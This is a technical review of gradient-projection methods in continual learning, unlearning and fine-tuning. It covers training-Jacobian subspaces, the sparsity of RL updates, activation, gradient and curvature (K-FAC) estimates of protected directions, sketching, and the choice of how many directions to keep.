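Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, measured how the final weights in unrestricted training respond to small shifts in the starting weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Its singular value decomposition pairs directions in the starting weights with directions in the final weights, and each singular value is the factor by which a shift along the starting direction grows or shrinks during training.

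They trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of handwritten digits, and its singular values fell into three groups:

- About 3,000 were almost exactly 1, and the starting and final directions were nearly identical. Shifts in this *bulk* subspace pass through training almost unchanged.
- About 500 were well above 1. Training magnifies shifts in this *chaotic* subspace.
- About 750 were below 1. Training partly cancels shifts in this *stable* subspace.

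Belrose and Scherlis then trained the network again, letting its weights change only along a limited number of directions of one kind. Training was effective with about 300 stable directions, or with about 1,000 from the chaotic end of the spectrum. Training on bulk directions failed until the set grew to about 4,000, which included many directions from outside the bulk. Training along all directions except the bulk ones worked about as well as ordinary training.

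During ordinary training, the weights also moved little within the bulk, so most of the movement took place in the remaining 1,800 or so dimensions. That is well below 4,810 but far more than the 300 that were enough for training.

The training Jacobian's bulk is different from the Hessian bulk of the previous section, where training worked well. Adding a third weight w that has no effect on the earlier two-weight loss, ½(1000x² + y²), shows the difference. Both y and w belong to the Hessian bulk because they lie outside the dominant direction. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 50,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent shrink a shift in the starting value of y to less than 1 percent of its size, but leave a shift in w unchanged. Only w therefore belongs to the training Jacobian's bulk, and changing w cannot lower the loss.

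Directions that training leaves alone can still affect behaviour. When Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained weights along bulk directions, predictions on ordinary test digits hardly changed, but on images of random noise the shifts had about as much effect as shifts in other directions. A direction can therefore look safe on retained data and still matter for other kinds of input. The experiment is tiny by current standards. For a network with 61,706 weights, they computed only the singular values, most of which were again close to 1.

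### Reinforcement-learning updates

The training Jacobian has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so it is impractical for large language models. Researchers instead compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The paper counts as reinforcement learning preference-training methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

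An update that changes few weights is sparse, but it need not be low-rank. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an update that changes every diagonal entry and nothing else affects 0.02 percent of the weights but has full rank, while one that adds 1 to every entry has rank 1. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates had, on average, more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts even tiny non-zero singular values, though. *GeoRA* (2026) found that a few large singular values dominate the full reinforcement-learning update, so a low-rank matrix can approximate it well.

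Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, even though the gradients are dense. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), about 99 percent of the stored weights did not change, although the underlying 32-bit update can be nearly dense.

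*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this rounding when comparing weights and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of them unchanged. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear. The number of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that AdamW, a common version of Adam, changed about 10 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, while SGD changed only 0.01 percent.

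Zhu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions of the pretrained weights. They approximated each weight matrix using its top singular directions and called the positions of the largest entries in that approximation the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the top singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.

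Smaller updates could explain part of this result. Rounding hides small changes to large weights, and a small update can rotate well-separated singular directions only slightly, whatever its direction. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that trained only selected weights. Training only the principal half made the slowest progress. Training the weights that were small or not principal, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed full training.

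### Whether tasks share a subspace

The more a new task overlaps with earlier ones, the less room projection leaves for it, so it matters whether tasks use the same few directions.

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for shared directions in more than 1,200 models. For 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, they found that 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the variation. They also extracted a 16-dimensional subspace from about 500 image classifiers and projected the weights of five unseen classifiers onto it. Average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 percent for the unseen classifiers, compared with a drop from 94.4 to 94.1 percent for classifiers from the original collection.

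Kaushik and colleagues analysed the image classifiers' complete weights, so some of the overlap they found may come from a shared starting point. They subtracted an average for each feature, but this does not remove a pretrained matrix that several models have in common. The image-classifier result therefore does not show that the changes made by fine-tuning share a subspace. The LoRA result avoids this problem because LoRA additions contain only what fine-tuning changed. The researchers describe universality as an empirical claim that their theory does not prove.

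A shared subspace can also leave out directions that a particular task needs. An image classifier trained by adjusting only its coefficients in the shared subspace reached 96.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 99.0 percent for full training. On a set of flower photographs it reached 90.1 percent, compared with 98.8 percent, so its error rate was about eight times as high.

Other comparisons find both shared and separate directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the top 16 output directions of pairs of updates. Updates trained on unrelated data overlapped, which the paper attributes to directions that fine-tuning uses in general. Updates that share directions can still differ, because they can push in opposite ways along the same direction. Even the updates from two runs on Wikipedia text with different random seeds had a cosine similarity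 of only 0.08 on a Qwen model.

*Domain Arithmetic* (2026) found that, in robot-control models, updates for the same task aligned strongly across different environments, which suggests that many directions are specific to the task.

The directions an update uses also depend on the training method. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared the top ten output directions of updates made with different losses. The smallest angle between the subspaces was typically 18.5 degrees for supervised fine-tuning and an offline form of GRPO, and 54.6 degrees for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

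Zhu and colleagues found that separate reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the weights changed by both runs made up 55 to 60 percent of those changed by either, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models were nearly perpendicular at each layer. Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts.

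### Why a sufficient subspace does not limit side effects

The toy problem with ten sums shows how a small subspace can be enough for a task and still cause side effects. Starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent moves all the weights in a group by the same amount, so it stays in a ten-dimensional subspace. It travels 1.96 units. A random ten-dimensional subspace also contains a solution, but that solution is typically about 90 units from the start, and more than 99.9 percent of the change's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the task.

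Suppose a retained output is the difference between two weights in the same group. Ordinary training and training in the random subspace both solve the task using ten dimensions. Ordinary training leaves the retained output at zero, but the solution in the random subspace typically changes it by about 4.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks using GRPO and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies try random changes to all the weights and average them, counting those that earn higher rewards more heavily. On an arithmetic task, the two methods reached 74.5 and 75.1 percent accuracy, but their updates were nearly perpendicular, and the one from evolution strategies was 87 times as long.

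Most of that length comes from random movement that the rewards do not correct. Hoy and colleagues calculate that this movement has an expected squared length of α²DT/N, where α is the learning rate, D the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the number of random changes tried per iteration. With α = 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 100 iterations and 30 changes per iteration, the expected length is about 87, which matches the measured 87.28.

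After all four tasks, evolution strategies had lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3 percent. But on IFEval, evolution strategies raised the score from 79.7 to 81.9 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4 percent.

A compact update can have side effects too. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights further along each update's direction, general abilities declined faster per unit of distance along the GRPO direction than along either the evolution-strategies direction or a random one.

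## Estimating the directions to protect

Even a compact update can have side effects, so the directions to protect must be estimated from measurements on retained data. Researchers use gradients of the model's outputs, activations entering each layer, gradients of a loss, or the curvature of a loss. These four options differ in what they keep unchanged, how much they restrict the update, and how much memory they need.

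### Gradients of the outputs

Farajtabar and colleagues build the protected subspace from the scores that a classifier gives to each class. For n retained examples and c classes, it is

span{∇fⱼ(xᵢ; θ*)}, for i = 1, …, n and j = 1, …, c,

where fⱼ is the score for class j and θ* holds the weights at the end of training on the old task. An update perpendicular to this subspace leaves all of these scores unchanged to first order, whichever weights it changes.

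With 1,000 examples and ten classes, storing a gradient for every class score means storing 10,000 gradients, each with one entry per network weight. To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues kept only the gradient of the correct class's score for each example. This leaves the other scores unprotected, so a prediction can still change if the score for a wrong class rises. Even so, it worked slightly better than keeping the gradients of all the scores or averaging them. They stored 200 gradients from each MNIST task and found that storing more brought diminishing returns.

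The Gram-Schmidt procedure turns the stored gradients into an orthonormal basis. It takes the gradients one at a time, subtracts from each its projection onto the directions already found, and scales the remainder to unit length to get a new basis vector. If nothing remains, the gradient was already in the subspace spanned by those directions. QR decomposition produces the same kind of basis from a whole matrix of gradients at once.

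### Activations entering a layer

A linear layer computes z = Wx, where x is the activation entering it. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, often called the output error. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, and zᵢ changes by xⱼ for each unit change in Wᵢⱼ. The gradient for that weight is therefore δᵢxⱼ, and for the whole matrix it is the outer product

∇_W L = δxᵀ.

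Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. The gradient of a batch is a sum of such matrices, so its rows lie in the span of the batch's inputs. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) used this fact to store activations instead of gradients. The same argument applies to convolutional layers, where the inputs are small patches of the image or feature map.

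Let the columns of U be a basis for the retained inputs to the layer. The projected step is

ΔW = −η δxᵀ(I − UUᵀ).

For any retained input x₀, (I − UUᵀ)x₀ = 0, so ΔWx₀ = 0 and the layer's output for x₀ does not change. For example, if the retained input is (1,1), the new input is (3,1) and the new output error is (1,−2), the gradient has rows (3,1) and (−6,−2). Projection turns these rows into (1,−1) and (−2,2), which are both perpendicular to (1,1).

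This guarantee is exact for steps of any size because the layer's output is linear in its weights. It also holds for the whole network, because if the first layer's outputs for the retained examples don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the final output. Saha and colleagues point out that their method can therefore use higher learning rates than a method based on stored output gradients.

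However, the constraint also rules out every change to a layer's output on retained data, including changes that would not affect the network's final output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, protecting one input direction removes 4,096 dimensions from the space of possible weight changes, one for each row of W. Protecting 200 input directions removes 819,200 of the 16.8 million dimensions, or about 5 percent, whereas protecting 200 output gradients removes at most 200.

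To find the basis, Saha and colleagues run a random sample of training examples through the network and collect each layer's activations as the columns of a matrix R. The left singular vectors of R with the largest singular values form the basis U. After a later task, they remove the part of the new activations that already lies in U, decompose the rest and add the main directions to the basis. These updates took 0.2 percent of total training time on a sequence of scrambled-digit tasks and 30 percent on a sequence of photograph tasks with only ten passes through the data per task.

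Another option is to compute the eigenvectors of the activation covariance C = RRᵀ, the sum of xxᵀ over the retained inputs. These eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of R, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) describes Adam-NSCL, a continual-learning method that projects updates onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. In practice few eigenvalues are exactly zero, and according to *LibContinual* (2025) the method includes eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to a chosen multiple of the smallest one.

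The covariance C has a fixed size however many examples go into it, and covariances from different tasks can be added. For any direction v, vᵀCv is the sum of (x·v)² over all inputs x, so it is zero only if v is perpendicular to every input. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) uses this property to find directions that are safe for all earlier tasks without storing those tasks' activations.

### Biases, normalisation and attention

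The condition ΔWx = 0 covers only weights that multiply the activation. Many layers also add a bias b, and any change to b shifts the output for every input. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases, and *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* freezes the biases. Another option is to treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Projection then protects it along with the other weights, provided the extra input is included in U.

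Normalisation layers rescale activations and usually apply a trained scale and shift to each coordinate. Changing a shift alters the output for all inputs, and changing a scale alters it wherever that coordinate is not zero, so there is usually no safe direction to project onto. Saha and colleagues trained the scales and shifts on the first task only. Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the data's mean and variance, which can drift even if all the trained parameters are frozen. In one experiment in *FOGO*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) held these averages fixed.

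Attention layers let tokens exchange information through queries, keys and values, which linear layers compute from each token's activation. If projection protects the activations of every retained token, the queries, keys and values stay the same, and so does the output of attention.

The guarantee fails when training changes something other than these matrices. Prompt tuning, for example, freezes the weights and trains extra vectors, called prompts, that enter the network alongside the input. The prompts pass through normalisation and then interact nonlinearly with the other tokens. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, derived two conditions that together keep the output fixed. Changing the prompts must not alter how strongly the image tokens attend to them, or the information the image tokens take from them. Both conditions assume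 that the mean and spread of the prompts stay constant. Training encourages this with a penalty but doesn't enforce it, so the protection is approximate.

State-space layers, which process a sequence by updating a running state, need a similar analysis. *Mamba-CL* (2024) derives a condition on the updates to each of four parameter groups. Updates to two of the groups must be perpendicular to the layer's input features, and updates to the other two must be perpendicular to quantities computed inside the layer.

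### Gradients of a loss

A simpler approach is to protect the gradients of a loss on a reference set:

span{∇ℓ₁, …, ∇ℓₙ},

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Each of these losses then stays unchanged to first order. This needs one gradient per example however many outputs the model has, and it covers biases and normalisation parameters too. But it protects only one combination of the outputs for each example, so individual outputs can change if their effects on the loss cancel.

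Averaging the gradients before projecting takes less computation but gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose two retained examples have loss gradients (1,2,0) and (1,−2,0), which average to (1,0,0). A step of (0,0.1,0) is perpendicular to the average, but to first order it raises one loss by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. If the projection uses both gradients, it only permits steps along (0,0,1), which change neither loss to first order.

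*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar et al., 2025) compared two projections for making Whisper-Tiny, a speech-recognition model, forget one speaker. Each step drew a batch of retained recordings and made the unlearning gradient orthogonal to either the batch's average gradient or all its individual gradients. The share of words transcribed wrongly on a general test set rose from 11.1 percent before unlearning to 29.4 percent with the average gradient and 26.9 percent with individual gradients. These means over five speakers are close, but the standard deviation was 14.1 points with the average gradient and 0.6 with individual gradients. The gap between the means was much wider when only LoRA adapters were trained, with 41.2 percent of words wrong using the average gradient and 16.4 percent using individual gradients.

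Individual gradients take more memory and computation. Shamsian and colleagues report that, for a vision transformer with 86 million weights, QR decomposition used 2.86 trillion of the 29.84 trillion operations in each step. With LoRA, which left 884,000 weights to train, the decomposition used 0.03 trillion of 17.72 trillion.

Even individual loss gradients shrink as the model's error shrinks, as explained earlier. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss,

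∇ℓ = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇fⱼ,

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that class's score enters with a factor of only −0.001. At a perfect fit every factor is zero, so the example adds nothing to the protected subspace.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, proved a related result for unlearning. If a model fits all its training data exactly, any single update built from loss gradients on the retained and forget data is zero, apart from any random noise the method adds. They instead look for updates perpendicular to the gradients of the model's outputs on the retained data.

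The algorithm also affects how much a small gradient matters. Gram-Schmidt and QR rescale each new direction to unit length, so a tiny gradient counts as much as a large one, even if most of it is rounding error. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by the total squared length of the gradients along them, so a cut-off tends to drop the small gradients of the examples that the model fits best. Language models seldom predict text perfectly, so their loss gradients are rarely zero, but the tokens they predict least well have the most influence on the result.

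### Curvature

At a minimum of the retained loss, a small parameter change Δθ raises the loss by about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. The directions to protect are therefore the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues.

The Hessian H of a large model is too big to store, but a computer can multiply it by a vector v without building it. The product Hv is the gradient of ∇L·v with v held fixed, and computing it takes only a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Lanczos iteration uses these products to find the top eigenvectors. It starts from a random vector, and in each round it multiplies the newest vector by H and makes the result perpendicular to the vectors it already has. After m rounds, H restricted to the span of these vectors is an m × m matrix, small enough to decompose directly. The largest eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate those of H,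 and its eigenvectors give the corresponding directions in the full space of weights. The largest, well-separated eigenvalues converge first.

Large language models are usually not at a minimum of the retained loss. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, a method for editing facts in language models, therefore measure change by the Bregman divergence. This takes the change in loss and subtracts the part that is linear in the change of the outputs. To second order, what remains is ½ΔθᵀGΔθ, with

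G = E[JᵀH_out J].

Here J holds the output gradients and H_out is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and for the usual language-model loss it equals the Fisher matrix. If GΔθ is exactly zero, the predictions don't change to first order, and the subtracted part is also zero. If GΔθ is only close to zero, the retained loss can still change through the subtracted part.

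Using G only partly solves the problem of confident predictions, because H_out also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, H_out is proportional to 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, while the empirical Fisher is proportional to 0.001², or one millionth. With squared error, H_out stays constant however well the model fits.

G is also too large to store for a big layer, so Ikram and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced this method to speed up training. For one example, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to W is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. The layer's part of the Fisher matrix is the average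 of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ). The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC takes the two averages separately:

F ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ggᵀ].

The Kronecker factorization is exact if aaᵀ and ggᵀ vary independently. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. The order of the factors depends on whether the code flattens W by columns or by rows. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature and most software use opposite conventions.

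The eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are the products of each eigenvalue of A with each eigenvalue of S. Ikram and colleagues use this to project a gradient without building the projector. They express the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of A and S, set the entries with large eigenvalue products to zero, and convert the result back to the original basis.

A small case shows how this differs from protecting activations. Let A have eigenvalues 100 and 1, and S have eigenvalues 1 and 0.001.

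| | Output direction with eigenvalue 1 | Output direction with eigenvalue 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Input direction with eigenvalue 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Input direction with eigenvalue 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

An activation method that protects the stronger input direction removes the whole top row, while K-FAC with a cut-off of 0.5 removes the left column. K-FAC allows changes to a common input if they hardly affect the predictions, and blocks changes to a less common input if they strongly affect the predictions.

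Ikram and colleagues proved that any weight change that leaves a layer's output unchanged for the retained inputs also has zero Gauss-Newton curvature. The exact activation constraint is therefore at least as strict as the exact curvature constraint. As the table shows, this is not guaranteed when each method keeps only its strongest directions.

They also compared the methods on a small image classifier trained on MNIST and then fine-tuned on pictures of clothing. The Hessian gave a good trade-off between accuracy on the old and new tasks, and the Gauss-Newton matrix was close behind. K-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton result, while the activation covariance did worse. The exact matrices are too large to compute for a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate K-FAC is at that scale.

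### Storage and sketching

Storage needs differ enormously, even for a single layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights:

| Stored for the layer | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Activation basis with 200 directions | 819,200 |
| One example's gradient | 16.8 million |
| Activation covariance | 16.8 million |
| K-FAC's two matrices | 33.6 million |
| 200 example gradients or Hessian eigenvectors | 3.36 billion |
| Full Hessian or Fisher matrix | 281 trillion |

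At four bytes per number, 200 gradients take 13.4 gigabytes and the activation basis takes 3.3 megabytes. A single token's gradient can be stored as the two vectors δ and x, which have 8,192 numbers in total. But a language model's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a text, and at 2,048 tokens the separate vectors take as much space as the full matrix.

Sketching stores a compressed summary of the gradients instead of the gradients themselves. *SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses a matrix Y with one row per weight and k columns. For each new gradient g, the method draws a vector ω of k random numbers and adds gωᵀ to Y. Each column of Y is then a different random mixture of all the gradients so far, and an orthonormal basis for the columns approximates the span of those gradients. Y stays the same size as more examples arrive, but with 200 columns it takes as much memory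 as 200 gradients.

The sketch's error depends on how concentrated the gradients are. Under Min and colleagues' bound, a sketch with k = 200 misses on average at most about twice the squared gradient length that lies outside the best 99-dimensional subspace. The sketch never adds a direction outside the span of the gradients, so it does not block updates unnecessarily. At equal memory, it tended to outperform storing a random subset of gradients or the main directions from each task.

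Randomised singular value decomposition uses the same idea for a large activation matrix R. It multiplies R by a random matrix with slightly more columns than the number of directions wanted and finds an orthonormal basis Q for the result. It then decomposes the much smaller matrix QᵀR and uses Q to convert the singular vectors back to the original space.

In *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) summarise training gradients with Frequent Directions, a deterministic sketching algorithm. The algorithm keeps a small matrix, appends the main directions of each new gradient, and uses singular value decomposition to shrink the result back to the matrix's original size.

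It also matters which side of the gradient the projector multiplies. For a layer that computes Wx, the outputs for old inputs stay fixed if the projector acts on the input side, as in G(I − UUᵀ), where G is now the new gradient. Cheng and colleagues instead use (I − MMᵀ)G, where M spans the output side of the old gradients. This keeps the old losses unchanged to first order, but it does not in general keep the layer's outputs fixed, although they state that it does. Suppose an old example has input (1,1) and output error (1,0), and a new one has the same input and output error (0,1). Their projector leaves the new gradient unchanged, so the update changes the second output for (1,1).

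Nguyen and colleagues compress each row of an update by multiplying it by a random matrix whose entries are 1 or -1, which approximately preserves the distances between rows. This step can't be reversed exactly, so they estimate the corresponding correction to the full update. When the data from old tasks never return, they instead store full-size eigenvectors of the covariance of past updates. In one comparison, this took 13.5 megabytes, compared with 12.9 for Saha and colleagues' method.

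### Choosing the retained data

Projection can protect only behaviour that is represented in the retained data, so the data should include every kind of behaviour worth keeping, in the format people will use with the model. For example, encyclopedia text may not activate the directions that a chat model needs to keep refusing certain requests. The data should also leave out the behaviour the update is meant to change, since protecting it would block the update.

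A layer with 4,096 inputs needs at least 4,096 activation vectors before the estimated covariance can have full rank. With 1,000 vectors, at least 3,096 eigenvalues are zero because the sample is too small, and the corresponding directions look safe to update even if they are not.

A small general sample can work well. Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia text to represent the abilities of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied the sample from 10 to 100,000 passages. As few as 100 passages were enough to maintain strong scores on general tests after 3,000 factual edits, while editing without projection did serious damage. Each passage contains many tokens, so 100 passages supply far more than 100 activation vectors. However, a model can lose a rare ability without a noticeable drop in its scores on broad tests.

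A proxy that differs from the original data is riskier. Shamsian and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR10 and then made it forget some of its training images. They substituted ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes for the retained data, and the classifier was only 49 percent accurate on these pictures. The classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR10 test set fell from 82.0 to 68.4 percent. Gaps in the protected subspace may not explain the whole drop, because the method also trains on the proxy images, and fine-tuning on those images alone lowered test accuracy to 67.8 percent.

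When there are no retained data, *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the weights as a proxy. It restricts each update to the directions with the smallest singular values in the current weight matrix, assuming that they hold little existing knowledge. However, a small singular value means only that the layer responds weakly to an input direction v. Retained activations may still have large components along v that are suppressed by the trained weights, and an update along v would make the layer respond to them. Ruling this out requires activations from retained data.

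## Choosing how many directions to keep and testing the estimate

Singular value decomposition ranks directions from strongest to weakest, but it doesn't determine how many to keep. Most methods keep just enough of the strongest directions to capture a set share of the energy. This rule controls how much of the measured data the protected subspace covers, but it doesn't ensure that a second sample of the same kind of data would give the same directions.

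### The energy threshold

For a matrix of retained activations with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the rule keeps the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ ε,

where ε is the threshold. Suppose a layer has seven inputs and the singular values are 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Directions kept | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% |
| 2 | 91.3% |
| 3 | 97.9% |
| 4 | 98.6% |
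| 5 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 100% |

A threshold of 95 percent keeps three directions. A threshold of 99 percent keeps five, which leaves only two for new learning.

If k is too small, an update ΔW that avoids the kept directions can still change the layer's retained outputs, because it acts on the part of each activation that lies outside those directions. Its typical effect on these outputs is at most √(1 − ε) times the largest effect that an unprotected update with the same top singular value could have. A 99 percent threshold therefore still permits up to 10 percent of that largest effect, and a 95 percent threshold permits up to 22 percent.

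The rule also favours common inputs. If one token in 200 activates a direction that no other token uses, and all activations have the same length, that direction holds 0.5 percent of the energy. A 99 percent threshold can discard it and leave the layer's response to those tokens unprotected.

If k is too large, the network has no room to learn. Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1, tuned for each dataset, and found that higher thresholds reduced forgetting on a sequence of photograph tasks. But in their ten scrambled-digit tasks, the protected subspace filled all 100 input dimensions of the second layer after six tasks, so that layer could not change during the last four. The network could still learn because the first layer, which held 87 percent of the weights, had free directions throughout.

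Free directions also help only if the new task's inputs use them. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) trained LoRA adapters that took input from only two fixed directions per layer. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 8.43 points higher with the two directions the task's activations used most than with the two they used least.

The exact threshold may matter less in large layers. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They confined each update to input directions outside the protected subspace. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a 99 percent threshold left an average of 702 of the 2,048 input directions free in the attention layers examined, ranging from 1,378 in the first layer to 393 in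 a late one. Mathematical accuracy held up at thresholds from 80 to 99 percent and dropped sharply at 75 percent, while accuracy on the new tasks barely changed. The worst-case limit at 80 percent is 45 percent of the unprotected effect, yet mathematical accuracy held up there, so the actual damage was probably far below the limit.

### Why the cut needs a gap

Principal angles measure how far apart two k-dimensional subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already matched. If U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂. The cosines are all 1 when the subspaces are identical and all 0 when they are perpendicular.

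The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far sampling error can rotate a subspace. Let C be the activation covariance that unlimited retained data would give, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Ĉ be the estimate from a sample, on the same scale. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a convenient version:

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√k ‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

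The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the k angles. On the right, ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error. The upper bound on the rotation is therefore proportional to the sampling error divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped.

In the seven-direction example, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values: 100, 25, 9, 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Suppose the sampling error is 0.1. The 95 percent threshold happens to cut after the third direction, where the gap between eigenvalues is 8. The bound is then 0.04, so the estimated subspace is almost exactly right. The 99 percent threshold cuts after the fifth direction, where the gap is 0.17 and the bound is 2.6. The left side of the inequality can never exceed 1.4, because only two directions lie outside the subspace, so a bound of 2.6 gives no assurance.

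A small error in the covariance can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. For example, an error of 0.02 in the off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 covariance matrix turns the top eigenvector by 0.6 degrees if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, but by 32 degrees if they are 1.01 and 0.99.

An unstable cut may lose little energy. In the example, swapping the fifth direction for the sixth loses only 0.12 percent of the total because the two are nearly equally strong. The direction left out therefore needs protection almost as much as the one kept.

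A stable k doesn't show that the subspace is stable. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) applied a 98 percent threshold to a language model's activations and found that k fell from 69 to 61 as the number of examples grew, then stayed at 61 or 62. Even if two samples both give a k of 61, their directions could differ.

### Gradient directions that do not repeat

The memory-saving optimizer GaLore periodically recomputes its gradient directions. If they change a lot between computations, the subspace may have moved or the estimates may be noisy. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, distinguished these explanations by comparing estimates made at the same training step.

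Thomas took a trained copy of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and computed gradients on separate minibatches of eight 512-token passages without changing the weights. For each of four weight matrices, Thomas compared the top 128 singular directions from two minibatches. The measure of distance, as a share of its maximum, was

√(1 − average cos θ),

where the average runs over the 128 principal angles. Estimates from the same step differed by 0.725 of the maximum. Across a full refresh interval during training, the figure was 0.742, so most of the apparent movement was present before any training took place.

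Both values are close to the distance expected by chance, which is about 0.80 for two random subspaces of the same size (128 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space). There may still be some real movement, especially early on, because the same-step distance rose from 0.65 to 0.71 over five training checkpoints.

Thomas counts the reproducible directions by adding up the squared cosines, which gives about 39 of 128. This count includes some chance agreement, since two random subspaces of this size would score about 21. If some directions repeated exactly and the rest were random, about 25 exact repeats would give a score of 39.

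The cause is the lack of a clear gap between singular values. The first few directions, up to about 20, hold half of the gradient's energy. After them the singular values decline smoothly, and the 128th is only about 0.5 percent larger than the 129th.

Averaging over more data helps little. Averaging 64 minibatches in each half lowered the distance by only about a quarter, to roughly 0.55, and the reduction was similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. If the weak directions were pure sampling noise, averaging N minibatches would shrink their singular values as N^(−1/2), or to an eighth of their size for N = 64. They shrank roughly as N^(−1/4), to about a third. Thomas concludes that the weak directions are mostly real signal, spread over many directions of similar strength.

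If the true average gradient has any gap after direction 128, enough data will eventually resolve it, though the amount needed may be impractical. The tests therefore don't establish Thomas's claim that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined.

Thomas ran the same-step test on eleven trained models, including seven sizes of Pythia. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Distance, as a share of the maximum | Reproducible directions out of 128 |
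|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.67 | 50 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 38 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | 25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 21 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.71 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 25 |
| ViT-B (images) | 0.53 | 76 |

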